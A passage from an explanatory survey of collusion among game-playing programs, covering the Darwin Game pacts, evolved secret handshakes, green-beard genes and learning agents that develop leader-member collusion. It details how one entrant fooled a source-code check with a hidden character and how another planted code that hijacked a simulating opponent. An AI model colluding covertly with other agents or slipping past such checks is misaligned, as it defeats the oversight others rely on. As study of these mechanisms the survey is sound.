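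The method misses sellers that punish a price cut for ever, as GRIM does. In a small game whose equilibria are all known, it classed 28 of the 101 as competitive, but 27 of those contained a high price protected by permanent punishment. It would probably miss a Southampton team too, because a member never punishes its leader. Eschenbaum and Meylahn also caution that a bottleneck can have an innocent cause, and that their method cannot establish agreement or intent. The number of questions also grows quickly with memory, and two prisoner's dilemma programs that consider the last fifteen rounds have more than a billion combinations to check.

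A reaction that looks like punishment may not be a threat. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examined 1,024 pairs of learned pricing programs and found that a price rise set off the same price war as a price cut, regardless of who the rival was. A tester who tried only price cuts would have mistaken this general reaction for a targeted one. The Graz paper made much the same mistake when it compared its suspects' behaviour with a match against tit-for-tat.

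Pairing programs with new partners is a useful check, but it does not show whether collusion was intended. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired programs that had trained with different rivals, their index of collusion fell from 0.65 to 0.14, where 0 is competitive pricing and 1 is monopoly pricing. The programs sustained high prices mainly with the partners they had trained with, although nobody had given them a handshake or told them to collude.

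## The Darwin Games: separate authors make a pact and some betray it

Moves alone seldom reveal a deal between authors, but in two contests the authors described their deals. Both contests used the Darwin Game, which students on a university course played in 2001 and users of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, played in 2020. Each time, a group of entrants agreed beforehand that their programs would favour one another, and the winner was someone who had joined the group and betrayed it.

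### Dividing five points

The organiser of the second contest, who goes by the name lsusr, set out the rules in *The Darwin Game* (2020). On each turn, two programs simultaneously name a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each program scores the number it named. Otherwise, neither scores. Two programs can therefore share the points equally by taking turns naming 3 while the other names 2, which gives each an average of 2.5 points a turn. A greedy program names 3 every time.

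This is the Nash bargaining game, as a commenter pointed out, although lsusr called it a variation on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the Nash game, two parties divide a fixed sum by each stating a demand. The best reply to a program that names 3 is to name 2, because 2 points are better than none, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to a defector is to defect. A program that holds out against a greedy opponent loses points, but one that gives in helps the opponent to grow.

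Every entrant starts with 100 copies of their program. In each round, the organiser pairs all the copies at random, and each pair plays a match of about a hundred turns. Each program's share of the total points, counting all its copies, becomes its share of the pool in the next round. A program that keeps scoring slightly above average eventually takes over the pool, and one that keeps scoring below average dies out.

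### The first pact and its three-move signal

Zvi Mowshowitz (2017) describes the 2001 contest from memory in *The Darwin Pregame*, part of a series of blog posts. About thirty students, including Mowshowitz, each described a program to their professor, who coded it. A classmate called David used the course mailing list to assemble a large group. Mowshowitz was not in the group and learned of it only after the first round.

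The group's programs would open with 2, 0 and 2. If the opponent did the same, the two would share the points fairly from then on. If not, they would name 3 on every remaining turn. Slany and Kienreich would call this pact a democracy at war because it had no leader.

The size a group like this needs to succeed depends on how often outsiders give in. Suppose that loyal programs make up a share *x* of the pool, and ignore the points lost to signalling. If outsiders never give in, a loyal program averages 2.5*x* points a turn and an outsider averages 2.5(1 − *x*), so the group grows only if it has more than half the pool. This is the same condition as in the Graz paper for hostile equals. If outsiders always give in, a loyal program scores half a point a turn more than an outsider, however small the group is. Mowshowitz's own program gave in on every other turn against an opponent that kept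 naming 3. In a field of such programs, the group would need more than 40% of the pool.

One reader of *The Darwin Pregame* simulated a population of 28% loyal programs, 31% outsiders that gave in and 41% outsiders that held out. The loyal group eliminated everyone else, but when 30% gave in and 42% held out, the group was eliminated instead. Outsiders that give in score better than those that hold out, so their share rises, and a group that survives long enough can exploit them.

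In the actual contest, the loyal programs dropped from 100 copies to about 98 in the first round, while Mowshowitz's rose to about 109. Three programs, including David's, reached about 130. These three had sent the signal and cooperated with the group as promised, but they had also cooperated with outsiders instead of attacking them, so they benefited from the group's cooperation without the losses that came from fighting outsiders. The loyal programs couldn't detect this, because every match was separate and the betrayers treated loyal programs exactly as agreed.

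The loyal programs died out, and the three betrayers and Mowshowitz soon made up the entire pool. David finished fourth, so one of the other two betrayers won. Mowshowitz estimates that about two more loyal programs would have let the group grow and wipe out nearly everyone else. He also thinks the signal was badly chosen, because naming 0 on the second turn let opponents score freely. The signal 2, 5, 2 would have kept them from scoring on that turn, whatever they named.

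David's classmates were furious. Mowshowitz found the betrayal entirely predictable, since anyone who cared about winning had good reason to send the signal and then cooperate with everybody. Under the agreement, each student was supposed to attack outsiders for the group's benefit, even though this hurt their own program, and the game provided no way to check whether they did.

### A pact written into the code

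In 2020, lsusr changed the game so that programs could read their opponent's source code and know which round it was. Two copies of the same program automatically received 2.5 points each per turn. The rules encouraged entrants to coordinate with other people but treated coordination between one person's separate entries as cheating.

A player called Vanilla_cabs proposed a new pact in the comments, saying that the earlier group had nearly eliminated the other programs before one member exploited it. By Mowshowitz's account, three members betrayed that group, and the loyal programs lost ground from the first round. But Vanilla_cabs was right that the group's weakness was having no way to enforce its agreement.

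The proposed remedy was CloneBot, a program that cooperated only with opponents running the same code. Each partner could add a private section, called the payload, which would take over in round 90. The group expected to have eliminated the outsiders by then, so its members could compete with each other for first place. Every partner therefore had a chance of winning, unlike the members of the Southampton team.

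Taleuntum (2020), in *Explanation of my strategy and thought process in chronological order*, printed the finished code. At the start of a match, it identifies an opponent in four steps:

1. It reads its own source code and its opponent's, and removes differences in tabs and line endings.
2. It cuts both texts at the line where the payload begins.
3. It compares everything before that line and rejects the opponent if there is any difference.
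4. It checks that every line of the opponent's payload is indented by at least eight spaces, so that nobody can use the payload to overwrite the shared code.

Two clones also have to decide which of them names 3 first. They compare their payloads alphabetically and combine this with the difference in length and the round number, so that the advantage shifts between them over time. They therefore lose no points to recognition or turn-taking, and each scores 250 in a 100-turn match. In 2001, two loyal programs each scored only 4 of a possible 7.5 points during the signal, and then had to settle who would go first.

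Against outsiders, the clones became more aggressive as the contest went on. In round 0, a clone opened with 2 half the time and often backed down if both sides named 3. The chance of each fell steadily and was zero from round 60.

Vanilla_cabs also reduced the risk of ending up in a group too small to win. Players could pledge privately, and the pact would go ahead only if more than five did. Keeping the names secret stopped early recruits from worrying about low numbers and made it harder for them to make deals without the organiser. Ten names eventually appeared: arxhy, DaemonicSigil, Emiya, frontier64, Lanrian, Multicore, philh, simon, Taleuntum and Vanilla_cabs. Eight submitted genuine clones, one submitted nothing, and Multicore submitted a program that only looked like a clone.

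### Partners who looked for a way out

Taleuntum, like Multicore, considered cheating, and admits to joining under false pretences to see the code. The code had a flaw that let the payload include a new version of a function that Python runs when it creates the program. Taleuntum planned to exploit this flaw until Vanilla_cabs fixed it, then found no other and stayed loyal.

Another partner, philh, found that the payload could redefine the shared functions. When Vanilla_cabs asked whether the code was airtight, philh answered, "I don't see anything I want to flag." After the repair, philh tried to persuade Vanilla_cabs to add a new hole, but Vanilla_cabs allowed only one harmless line of code. When lsusr mistakenly told philh that this line would lead to disqualification, philh kept quiet, hoping another partner would include it. A partner called simon did, but lsusr corrected the mistake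 and did not disqualify the program.

Vanilla_cabs had deliberately left the original weakness in the code to test whom to trust. Of roughly three people who saw the early code, only Lanrian reported it. Vanilla_cabs still didn't fully trust Lanrian, who had asked for the clones' random choices to be predictable so that programs that simulated their opponents could cooperate with the clones. The request turned out to be honest. But reporting the weakness didn't guarantee later loyalty, and Multicore had not taken the test.

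The partners also deceived one another about the fight due in round 90. Taleuntum falsely claimed to have submitted a program that crashed any simulator, hoping to discourage rivals from entering one. At least one partner believed this and said afterwards that they might otherwise have submitted a simulator.

### How Multicore passed the check

Multicore had planned to read the shared code once it was published. When Vanilla_cabs decided to keep it private, Multicore asked to join the group. The request came late, and Vanilla_cabs considered that Multicore might betray the group, but membership seemed dangerously close to the minimum. Multicore then commented on the code but deliberately avoided the subject of security.

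Multicore took more than eight hours to defeat the final version. The solution relied on an obscure character called the group separator. CloneBot split the source code into lines with Python's splitlines function, which treats that character as the end of a line, but Python does not treat it that way when it runs a program. The difference matters because Python ignores comments, the notes programmers write for human readers, and a comment continues until the line ends.

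In the function that chooses moves, Multicore replaced each line ending after the first comment with a group separator character. The check converted these characters back to ordinary line endings and found a perfect match. Python treated the same text as one long comment, skipped it and ran Multicore's own instructions. The program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, cooperated with the clones until round 90, as a real clone would, but it could also cooperate with outsiders and exploit weak programs.

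Another entrant, Measure, had warned of something similar. *The Darwin Game—Rounds 1 to 2* (2020) quotes Measure asking potential recruits how surprised they would be if someone got past the code check and defected. Measure also objected to the pact itself, arguing that everyone would prefer it not to exist but that, if it did, each player would be better off joining. Philh, who had tried to cheat, put the chance of a false clone at 5% and later called that figure embarrassing.

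### The final run and the faulty ones

Errors in lsusr's game engine spoiled the first published results, and the contest had two alternate runs before the official one. The results differed too much to be combined.

| | Official run | The "mutant" run, with a faulty engine |
|---|---|---|
| Did the clones reach round 90? | No | Yes |
| EarlyBirdMimicBot | Won | Died in round 243 |
| Winner | Multicore | Taleuntum |

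*The Darwin Game—Conclusion* (2020) reports the official run. Measure's program led for the first twenty rounds, and Multicore's overtook it during the next twenty. By round 1,208, Multicore's program was the only one left. The clones were eliminated before their payloads could run.

Eight genuine clones were about 15% of the 54 programs that lsusr had originally counted, well below the share they would need against outsiders that resisted. With so few clones, becoming more aggressive each round lost them points without eliminating their rivals. It helped Multicore, who received 2.5 points a turn from the clones while they gave outsiders less and less. This fits when the lead changed, but it doesn't prove that the betrayal decided the contest. Multicore asked who would have won without EarlyBirdMimicBot but didn't report a run that answered the question. Vanilla_cabs thought the pact had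 probably been instrumental in Multicore's victory.

Mowshowitz also entered a program, which belonged to no pact and finished third. He observed that once all the survivors cooperate with one another, the one with the largest share wins, because copies of the same program cooperate perfectly. An early gain, such as the one Multicore got from the clones, could therefore decide the game much later.

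### Two helpers with a password

Multicore also arranged a small team of the kind Southampton had used, with one leader and two members. Two people who had no time to write proper entries agreed to submit a program called PasswordBot, which named 3 on the first two turns. If its opponent named 2 both times, it named 2 for the rest of the match. Otherwise it kept naming 3.

EarlyBirdMimicBot could work out the password without having it stored in its code. It simulated what would happen after every possible short sequence of 2s and 3s, and found that giving in twice would make PasswordBot give in for good. To limit the risk of running other people's code, it simulated only programs with no more than two opening brackets. In the official run, only its helpers met that condition.

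In a 100-turn match between the leader and a helper, the leader scored 298 points and the helper 202. An outsider that didn't open with 2, 2 could score at most about 200 against a helper, and one that never gave in scored nothing. In a field of 54, two helpers would account for just under 4% of the leader's first matches. Averaged over all its matches, the leader would gain about 4 points per match on an outsider that always gave in and 11 on one that never did, or roughly 1.5% to 4.5% of the 250 points that fair sharing earns. The advantage would last only as long as the helpers kept their share of the pool.

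The two sacrificial programs could have helped the leader more. If they had named 0 while it named 5, it would have scored 5 points a turn, but the simulator considered only 2 and 3 to save time. Multicore had also intended PasswordBot to play tit-for-tat against outsiders, and its hostile play against them was a mistake. In an unofficial test with eight programs, Taleuntum found that the helpers gave Multicore an early lead that later disappeared. Multicore concluded from the official run that the simulation had probably been unnecessary.

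Whether the rules allowed the helpers depends on who counts as their author. The helpers appear to satisfy the wording, which encouraged coordination between people, provided that the two people who entered them had LessWrong accounts older than the contest announcement. The organiser showed them as part of Multicore's team in an early chart and did not object to the win. But the two people seem to have contributed little more than their names. One author designed the helpers and was the only one who stood to gain.

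The helpers' owners had already given up on competing seriously, so they lost almost nothing by serving someone else. The pact's recruits wanted to win, and Vanilla_cabs attracted them by offering equal treatment and a final contest open to all. The recruits were willing to cooperate for a time, but the main pact didn't require any of them to lose on purpose. This is a reason to be careful about applying Southampton's results to independent authors.

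### A second pact hidden inside the first

Two of the clones had a further agreement that the other partners couldn't see. A Very Social Bot's payload contained the phrase "Neo: I know Kung Fu", and a_comatose_squirrel's contained "Morpheus: Show me". Each searched its opponent's source code for the other's phrase. If it found the phrase, it would keep cooperating after round 90, when the general truce ended.

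In round 150, A Very Social Bot would name 5 on every turn and its partner, a_comatose_squirrel, would name 0. Each of their matches would end 500 to 0, transferring much of a_comatose_squirrel's share of the next pool to its ally. This planned sacrifice for a leader would have come only after both programs had received sixty rounds of protection.

The plan failed even in the mutant run, where, according to lsusr, neither strategy got to activate and a_comatose_squirrel died in round 127. In the official run, no clone lived long enough for the payloads to matter. The evidence shows that two entrants made such a plan, but not that it would have worked.

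Vanilla_cabs, the pact's founder, was probably one of the two. In a reply to Taleuntum, Vanilla_cabs mentioned an offer that affected their payload, and lsusr later thanked Vanilla_cabs for keeping the "nested clique" secret. The founder had collected everyone's pledges and so knew about a side agreement that put the other partners at a disadvantage. The side agreement didn't break the shared code, which checked a payload's indentation but not its meaning.

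### Recognition by moves and by source code

A program can decide whether to cooperate by checking its opponent's moves or source code. A sequence of moves such as 2, 0, 2 shows only that the opponent's author knows the signal, while matching source code also shows how the opponent will behave, as long as the check reads the code the same way as the computer that runs it.

| Problem | Recognition by moves | Recognition by shared source code |
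|---|---|---|
| Points lost in recognition | Some in every match | None |
| Accidents caused by noise | Can break recognition | Cannot affect a comparison of texts |
| An outsider learns the secret | Can collect favours and break the promise | Must copy the shared code and so keep the promise |
| A partner treats outsiders differently from what was agreed | Invisible to the other partners | Prevented, unless the check has a flaw |
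| A partner never enters | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Private deals about what happens later | Not prevented | Not prevented |

The third row describes an improvement on the teams of 2004 and 2005. In those teams, an impostor that learned the leader's signals could exploit the members. Anyone who copies CloneBot exactly, invited or not, joins the pact and helps it until round 90. Vanilla_cabs hoped that a few uninvited copies would increase the group's numbers.

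The method works only where programs can see their opponent's true source code, which they couldn't do in the 2004 and 2005 contests. The partners also still had to trust one another, but at an earlier stage, when they examined the check for errors. Anyone who found an error could gain by saying nothing. Publishing the code would have let more people look for flaws, but Vanilla_cabs feared that it would also help outsiders adapt.

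Access to source code also endangered programs that ran an opponent's code instead of just reading it. AbstractSpyTreeBot, entered by Zack_M_Davis, simulated its opponents to predict their moves. Measure hid instructions in MeasureBot that, when simulated, replaced AbstractSpyTreeBot's method of choosing moves with one that always named 0. MeasureBot then named 5 and could win their matches by 500 points to 0. A fully obedient member would have given its leader the same score, but MeasureBot could get it without any agreement from Zack_M_Davis.

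## Recognition that nobody agreed on, in evolved and trained strategies

People chose the signals in all the cases so far, whether one author wrote every program or several authors made a pact. Signals can also arise without a plan, in populations where random changes produce new strategies and the higher-scoring ones spread. For such a population to do what Southampton's team did, its strategies have to recognise their own kind, treat them better than strangers, and give up points so that one of them comes out ahead. A population can develop one or two of these behaviours without the others.

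### A secret handshake among defectors

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, worked out how a signal could break up a population stuck in a bad habit. Suppose that players meet at random for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and that everyone defects, for 1 point each. Then a mutant appears that carries a signal and looks for the same signal in others. It cooperates with players that carry the signal and defects on the rest, as they do on it. If a share *x* of the population carries the signal, the average scores are:

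- signaller: 3*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + 2*x*
- defector: 1

The signallers are ahead however rare they are, and they risk nothing against defectors, so they spread until they have replaced everyone else.

The next mutant can then show the signal and defect on everybody. Such a mimic is an impostor that nobody had to write. If mimics make up a share *y* of a population of signallers, the scores are:

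- mimic: 5(1 − *y*) + 1*y* = 5 − 4*y*
- honest signaller: 3(1 − *y*)

The mimic leads by 2 − *y*, so it spreads in turn until everyone shows the signal and nobody cooperates. Robson therefore claimed only that a population playing single-round games could reach cooperation temporarily.

Robson's main example was a coordination game, in which two players gain by making the same choice and one choice gives both a higher payoff. There the handshake can move a population permanently to the better choice, because a mimic that signals and then fails to match its partner lowers its own payoff. He also thought the argument seemed to make cooperation "ultimately inevitable" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players can retaliate. If signallers play tit-for-tat after recognising each other, a mimic that always defects earns 204 points in a 200-round match, while an honest signaller earns 600.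 But Robson assumed that signalling didn't reduce a player's payoff, whereas a program that signals with its moves usually loses points by doing so.

In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) make signallers lose *c* points at each meeting. Signallers then outscore defectors by 2*x* − *c*, where *x* is the signallers' share of the population, so they do worse than defectors while they are rare. If *c* is 0.1, they must reach 5% of the population by chance before selection favours them. Once mimics have made the signal worthless, a mutant with a different signal can start again, and the population cycles between cooperation and defection.

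The working paper states that cooperation prevails half the time on average as mutations become extremely rare. The abstract of the published version, *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, makes the safer claim that it prevails "a positive fraction of the time". In Wiseman and Yilankaya's simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods. It generally did best when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection and exploiting a cooperator paid little more than cooperating, although in some cases a larger reward for exploitation increased cooperation.

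*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020) notes that the secret handshake fails when the existing population already sends every possible message, because newcomers then have no unused signal. It can also fail if the existing players' behaviour leads newcomers to make a choice that leaves them worse off.

Recent simulations are consistent with this. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), signals and the responses to them evolved together. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived but never became dominant, and it remained open to exploitation. In the stag hunt, a coordination game where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, cooperation became nearly universal. A moderate rate of new signals helped cooperation, provided the rules for responding to them changed more slowly.

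### Green beards and false beards

Biologists discuss the same problem under the name "green-beard effect". William Hamilton devised it as a thought experiment, and Richard Dawkins named it in *The Selfish Gene*. The review *Selfish genetic elements* describes a green-beard gene as one that gives its carrier a visible label, lets the carrier recognise that label in others and makes it behave altruistically towards them. The gene can spread even if the carrier suffers, because the help goes to others with copies of the gene.

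The biological version of the mimic is a gene that produces the beard without the help. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* calls it a "falsebeard" gene and predicts that it will make this kind of altruism short-lived. The usual remedy is for one gene, or several genes almost always inherited together, to control both the label and the help. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains that biologists therefore expected green beards to be rare. CloneBot's comparison of source code was a similar remedy because it tied the label to the behaviour.

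Green beards do exist, for example in fission yeast. Cells with an active *gsf2* gene make a surface protein and stick preferentially to other cells that make it, forming clumps that protect them from stress. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* compared strains that were genetically identical apart from this gene, so ordinary kinship cannot explain which cells stick together. Cells that did not make the protein still harmed the producers when the two grew together.

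The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* offers a closer parallel to an impostor. Its cells recognise one another through a matching pair of genes, *tgrB1* and *tgrC1*. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* describes mutants with a disabled *tgrB1* that exploited their partners in mixed groups. A strain that lacked both genes could not exploit its partners, so a cheat needs a compatible signal. The cheats probably don't last in nature, because they produce few spores when they develop among their own kind.

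Changing the label also works for a time. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* compares this to fashion, where a few people use a new style to recognise one another and move on once everybody wears it.

### Strategies trained for points did not develop a handshake

Robson put the signal into his model by hand. Testing whether selection would discover one requires experiments in which strategies start without it. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against programs from the Axelrod library, an open collection with contributions from more than 50 people.

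Some of the adjustable programs were lookup tables that chose a move from the first and last few moves of the match, some were small neural networks, and others were finite state machines. A finite state machine has numbered states, each with a rule that uses the opponent's last move to determine the next move and the next state. An evolutionary algorithm trained most of the programs. By default it ran for 500 generations with 40 candidates in each. It scored every candidate against the opponents, carried the best 10 into the next generation and filled the other places with altered and recombined versions. The goal was the highest average score.

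Harper and colleagues then ran a round-robin tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match. Trained strategies took the first eleven places. The best, a lookup table, averaged 2.955 points per round. DBS, from the same family as Au's 2005 entry, came twelfth, and OmegaTitForTat, the Graz program, came fifteenth with 2.841.

These programs could have encoded a handshake, but the top scorers never defected first, so they had no way to distinguish themselves from the many other programs that open by cooperating. They didn't favour their own kind or sacrifice points for a leader. This is to be expected, because a program's score didn't include points gained by its copies, and an early defection would have ended cooperation with programs like the grudger.

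### Strategies trained to take over a population did

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, changed the goal. They used the Moran process, a standard model of a small population that stays the same size. Each step works as follows:

1. Every individual plays a 200-round match against every other.
2. The process picks one individual to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its total score.
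3. The offspring, which has the same strategy as its parent, replaces an individual chosen at random.

The steps repeat until only one strategy is left. Knight and colleagues trained three finite state machines, each to maximise its chance of being the one left. In each contest, the candidate started with half the places and one of 150 opponents held the other half. Training took fewer than 50 generations.

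| Strategy | States | Population in training | Noise in training | Handshake that evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF1 | 16 | 12 | None | C, C, D |
| TF2 | 16 | 10 | None | C, D, D |
| TF3 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 100 | None |

Nobody had programmed the handshakes or rewarded the candidates for having one. In TF1 the handshake is a path through the machine's states. TF1 cooperates in the first round, and if the opponent cooperates in the first two rounds, TF1 cooperates in the second and defects in the third. If the opponent also defects in the third round, TF1 moves to a state where it cooperates for as long as the opponent does. Almost no other strategy makes the same opening moves as a copy of TF1. Two copies earn 598 points each, only two fewer than a pair of tit-for-tat programs.

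TF1 also withstands at least simple mimics. Under its published rules, a program that played C, C, D against it and then always defected would earn 216 points, because TF1 soon retaliates. This supports Robson's argument about the repeated game.

Tit-for-tat fails the handshake by cooperating in round 3, and its match with TF1 ends in permanent mutual defection from round 7, with 213 points for TF1 and 208 for tit-for-tat. Whether this hostility pays depends on how many copies of TF1 there are. The published rules give these totals for a population of 12:

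| Copies of TF1 | Each TF1's total | Each tit-for-tat's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,343 | 6,208 |
| 5 | 3,883 | 4,640 |
| 6 | 4,268 | 4,248 |
| 7 | 4,653 | 3,856 |
| 11 | 6,193 | 2,288 |

Apart from a few points gained in the opening rounds, this matches the Graz team's rule that a group of equals hostile to outsiders needs more than half the field. Training began with the group at half the field, a large enough share for recognition to be useful. It also included weaker opponents. TF1 defects against an unconditional cooperator in half of all rounds and averages 4 points a round to the cooperator's 1.5.

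Knight and colleagues tested all three machines in a study of 164 strategies. They matched every possible pair in populations of 2 to 14, running 1,000 contests for each starting mix. A strategy that holds 13 of 14 places would keep control 92.9% of the time if scores made no difference. From that position, TF1 kept control in 99.7% of contests on average, TF2 in 99.5% and TF3 in 95.9%. Only Collective Strategy, whose authors designed it with a C, D handshake, did better than TF1, at 99.8%.

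The strategies with handshakes did much worse as lone invaders of a population of 14. TF2 ranked 30th and TF1 46th, while TF3 ranked 16th. The best invader was a machine trained for points, which took over the population 21% of the time. An invader has hardly any copies of itself to recognise, so it has to score well against strangers.

Recognition and favouritism both evolved here without being planned. Knight and colleagues concluded that the training goal caused the handshakes, because machines trained for points did not develop any. But TF3 had the same goal as the others and developed no handshake. It also had fewer states and was trained with a smaller population and some noise. With only one published machine for each set-up, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered. Noise is a plausible reason, since one wrong move can spoil a short handshake, but the main study did not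 test it.

The machines recognised a pattern of play, which a strategy from another source can share. TF2 also cooperated with Fortress3 and Fortress4, two machines from earlier work by other researchers, because they use a similar opening. Programs by different authors can therefore recognise each other by accident, without any agreement.

No leader appeared, and none could have appeared in TF1 or TF2. Neither machine makes random choices, so without noise two copies playing each other always make the same move in the same round, and one can never exploit the other. The reward also didn't favour sacrificing copies. A strategy's chance of supplying the next parent is its copies' share of all the points scored, and a round in which one copy exploits another yields 5 points in total, instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation.

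### A password on a grid where the top scorer takes over

Sacrifice can help a strategy spread under a different rule of reproduction. In *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Li, Li and colleagues (2018) put programs on a 200-by-200 grid, where each plays only its eight neighbours. After every generation, each site adopts the highest-scoring strategy in its neighbourhood. The coauthors included Jiawei Li, who wrote APavlov, and Graham Kendall, who had organised the 2004 contest.

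The strategy opens with the password C, D, C, C, D and always defects against any program that gets it wrong. Every copy begins as a leader, and in each generation a leader turns into a member with probability 0.7. Two leaders that have exchanged the password cooperate. A leader that meets a member exploits it for the rest of the match. The member plays the opposite of its partner's last move, the same simple rule that probably explained the suspicious play of ALT and TCO3 in 2005.

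Li and colleagues wrote the password, the roles and the 0.7 themselves. Recognition, favouritism and sacrifice therefore did not evolve, and the experiment shows only when such a design can spread. Their formulas show how much the members matter. For example, in a block of nine copies surrounded by tit-for-tat, with 50 rounds to a match, a leader in the middle of one side has five neighbours from its own group and three outsiders.

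| Program | Total from eight matches |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat with only tit-for-tat neighbours | 1,200 |
| Leader on the edge, no members beside it | 898 |
| Leader on the edge, three members beside it | 1,153 |
| Leader on the edge, four members beside it | 1,238 |
| Leader on the edge, five members beside it | 1,323 |

With four members beside it, the leader outscores every tit-for-tat program nearby, and its strategy takes over the neighbouring sites. If all nine copies were leaders, the one in the centre would score 1,168, enough to hold the block together, but the block could not grow. Recognition alone is therefore enough to keep the block intact, much as it was for TF1 and TF2, but the block needs sacrifice to expand.

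In simulations that began with equal numbers, the group eliminated tit-for-tat in 13 generations. It also defeated six strategies, one at a time, when it started with 20% of the sites. Against tit-for-tat, its numbers dropped sharply at first because scattered copies do badly, then recovered once clusters had formed.

Sacrifice works on this grid because only the highest score in a neighbourhood counts. A member's low score does the strategy little harm if the leader next to it wins the site for the same strategy. Li and colleagues, like Shalizi, expect the members of a team like Southampton's to die out in an evolving population. Their own design avoids this by continually turning new leaders into members.

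None of the six opponents had the password. A harder test would include a copy that exchanges the password but never takes the member role. Like a falsebeard gene, it would benefit from members in every generation without serving anyone itself. If such copies spread, the group would end up with only leaders and could no longer expand. The published simulations don't include this case.

### Two learners that share the winner's prize

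Goodman produced sacrifice without programming it, by changing who received the prize. Two learning agents played in a round robin with tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats, a grudger, an always-defector and an always-cooperator. The program with the highest score won all seven players' points and the others got nothing, except that the two learners were a team and split the prize evenly if either of them won.

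This makes serving a leader an easy choice. In a tournament with six rounds to a match, the 21 matches can produce at most 756 points, so each teammate's half of the prize is worth up to 378. If a learner lets its partner exploit it in a round when both could have cooperated, the prize shrinks by 1 point. The learner and its partner each lose half a point, but the learner gains several hundred if that round decides who wins.

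The agents learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each move after every possible history of the match. Each agent trained for 300 tournaments while its partner stayed almost unchanged, and then they swapped, over 20,000 tournaments in all. They could not see who their opponent was and could communicate only through their moves. Goodman deducted 3 points per opponent from the learners, because otherwise they could have won by defecting in the last round.

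All the winning strategies used the first two rounds to identify partners. The leader played D and then C. The member opened with C, did not retaliate, and from then on cooperated while the leader defected. It cooperated this way with no other program, and defected on outsiders often enough to keep them from winning.

All three steps appeared, but the leader may not have recognised its member. It played the same moves against tit-for-two-tats, so it may have learned only to exploit any opponent that doesn't retaliate. The member had the harder task of distinguishing its leader from the other programs.

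The team also had an incentive to treat outsiders better than Southampton's members did. The winner collected everyone's points, so a rival's points added to the team's reward as long as the rival finished behind. Goodman observed that such a team keeps increasing its reward by letting the others catch up, which made training unstable because a slight change could turn a narrow win into a loss.

Goodman trained 20 teams separately and then matched leaders with members from different teams. He reports that 85% of the training runs had at least one leader and member that could win together, and that "58% of training regime pairs" worked with both leaders. His wording leaves some doubt about what he counted, but collusion between agents from separate runs was clearly common. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's pricing programs, by comparison, lost most of their collusion when paired with new partners.

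The signals matched because the setting allowed few alternatives. A leader has to defect early to exploit lenient opponents, so the same defection can also identify it to a member. Goodman notes that the agents could have recognised each other with the roles in the signal reversed, but this never happened because the reversed openings would have lost points against the five outsiders.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to collusion between separate agents with no pact, but every agent had the same designer, learning method, opponents and reward. Most importantly, each member learned to serve a leader in training that gave it half the prize, and it continued to do so when paired with a stranger. The result shows that agents can find a common signal without agreeing on one, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to learn to sacrifice itself when it is rewarded only for its own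 score.

### Learners that keep their own scores

Learners with separate rewards usually start from mutual defection. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, recounts that researchers first saw independently trained agents defect continuously in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But agents that took into account how their own moves would change their opponent's learning rediscovered tit-for-tat when trained with one method, LOLA (Foerster and colleagues, 2018). With another, M-FOS (Lu and colleagues, 2022), they found extortion, a strategy that gives the extorter the larger share of any gains above mutual defection but still makes cooperation worthwhile for the opponent.

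*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents trained against a mixture of other learners and simple fixed strategies. The agents had to work out from their opponents' moves which kind they were facing, and they learned to cooperate with one another. When they were told who the opponent was, or trained against only one other learner, they collapsed into mutual defection.

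These agents recognised how an opponent was likely to respond, not whether it belonged to their own group. Giving them a label that identified the opponent destroyed cooperation. This is probably because an agent with the label no longer needs to adapt during the match, so its partner gains nothing by trying to influence it.

Extortion is the closest these learners came to having a leader. In one experiment, an agent trained against a fixed opponent that adapted during play learned to extort it and took the larger share of the reward. But the opponent gave in because resisting would have earned it even less, not to help the extorter. Extortion also does badly in larger populations. In Knight and colleagues' contests, an extortionate strategy called ZD-Extort-4 ranked 16th of 164 as an invader in a population of two but 145th in a population of 14, because extorters earn little from their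 own copies.

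## Tournament rules meant to make sacrifice useless

A team like Southampton's works only if its author can enter enough programs, the programs can recognise one another, the members stay in play while the leader exploits them, and the prize goes to the best single entry. Organisers have limited the number of entries, and some have tried removing low scorers during the contest. Theorists have looked for ways of picking a winner that give a group little reward for throwing matches to one of its members.

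### Limiting the number of entries

Each member adds at most 4 points a round to its leader's margin, and in only one of the leader's matches. If an author may enter *c* programs in a field of *n*, the leader's advantage over outsiders is at most 4(*c* − 1)/*n* points a round. The 2005 cap of 20 programs per institution allowed an advantage of up to 0.46 points a round in a league of 165. Rogers and colleagues won the noisy league that year with a full team. A cap of two in a field of 82 allows at most 0.05 points a round.

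Those last numbers come from a tournament that twelve computer science students at the University of Dortmund ran in 2005, with a limit of two programs per person. *Endbericht der PG 474*, their final project report (Baranski, Ehlers and colleagues, 2006), describes ten of the programs as leaders with one member each. Two of these leaders, Netzer and Meister, took the first two places, while the lowest came 53rd. With only one member to help it, a leader already had to be a strong player to place high. Against outsiders, Netzer played an elaborate mixture of tit-for-tat and Gradual.

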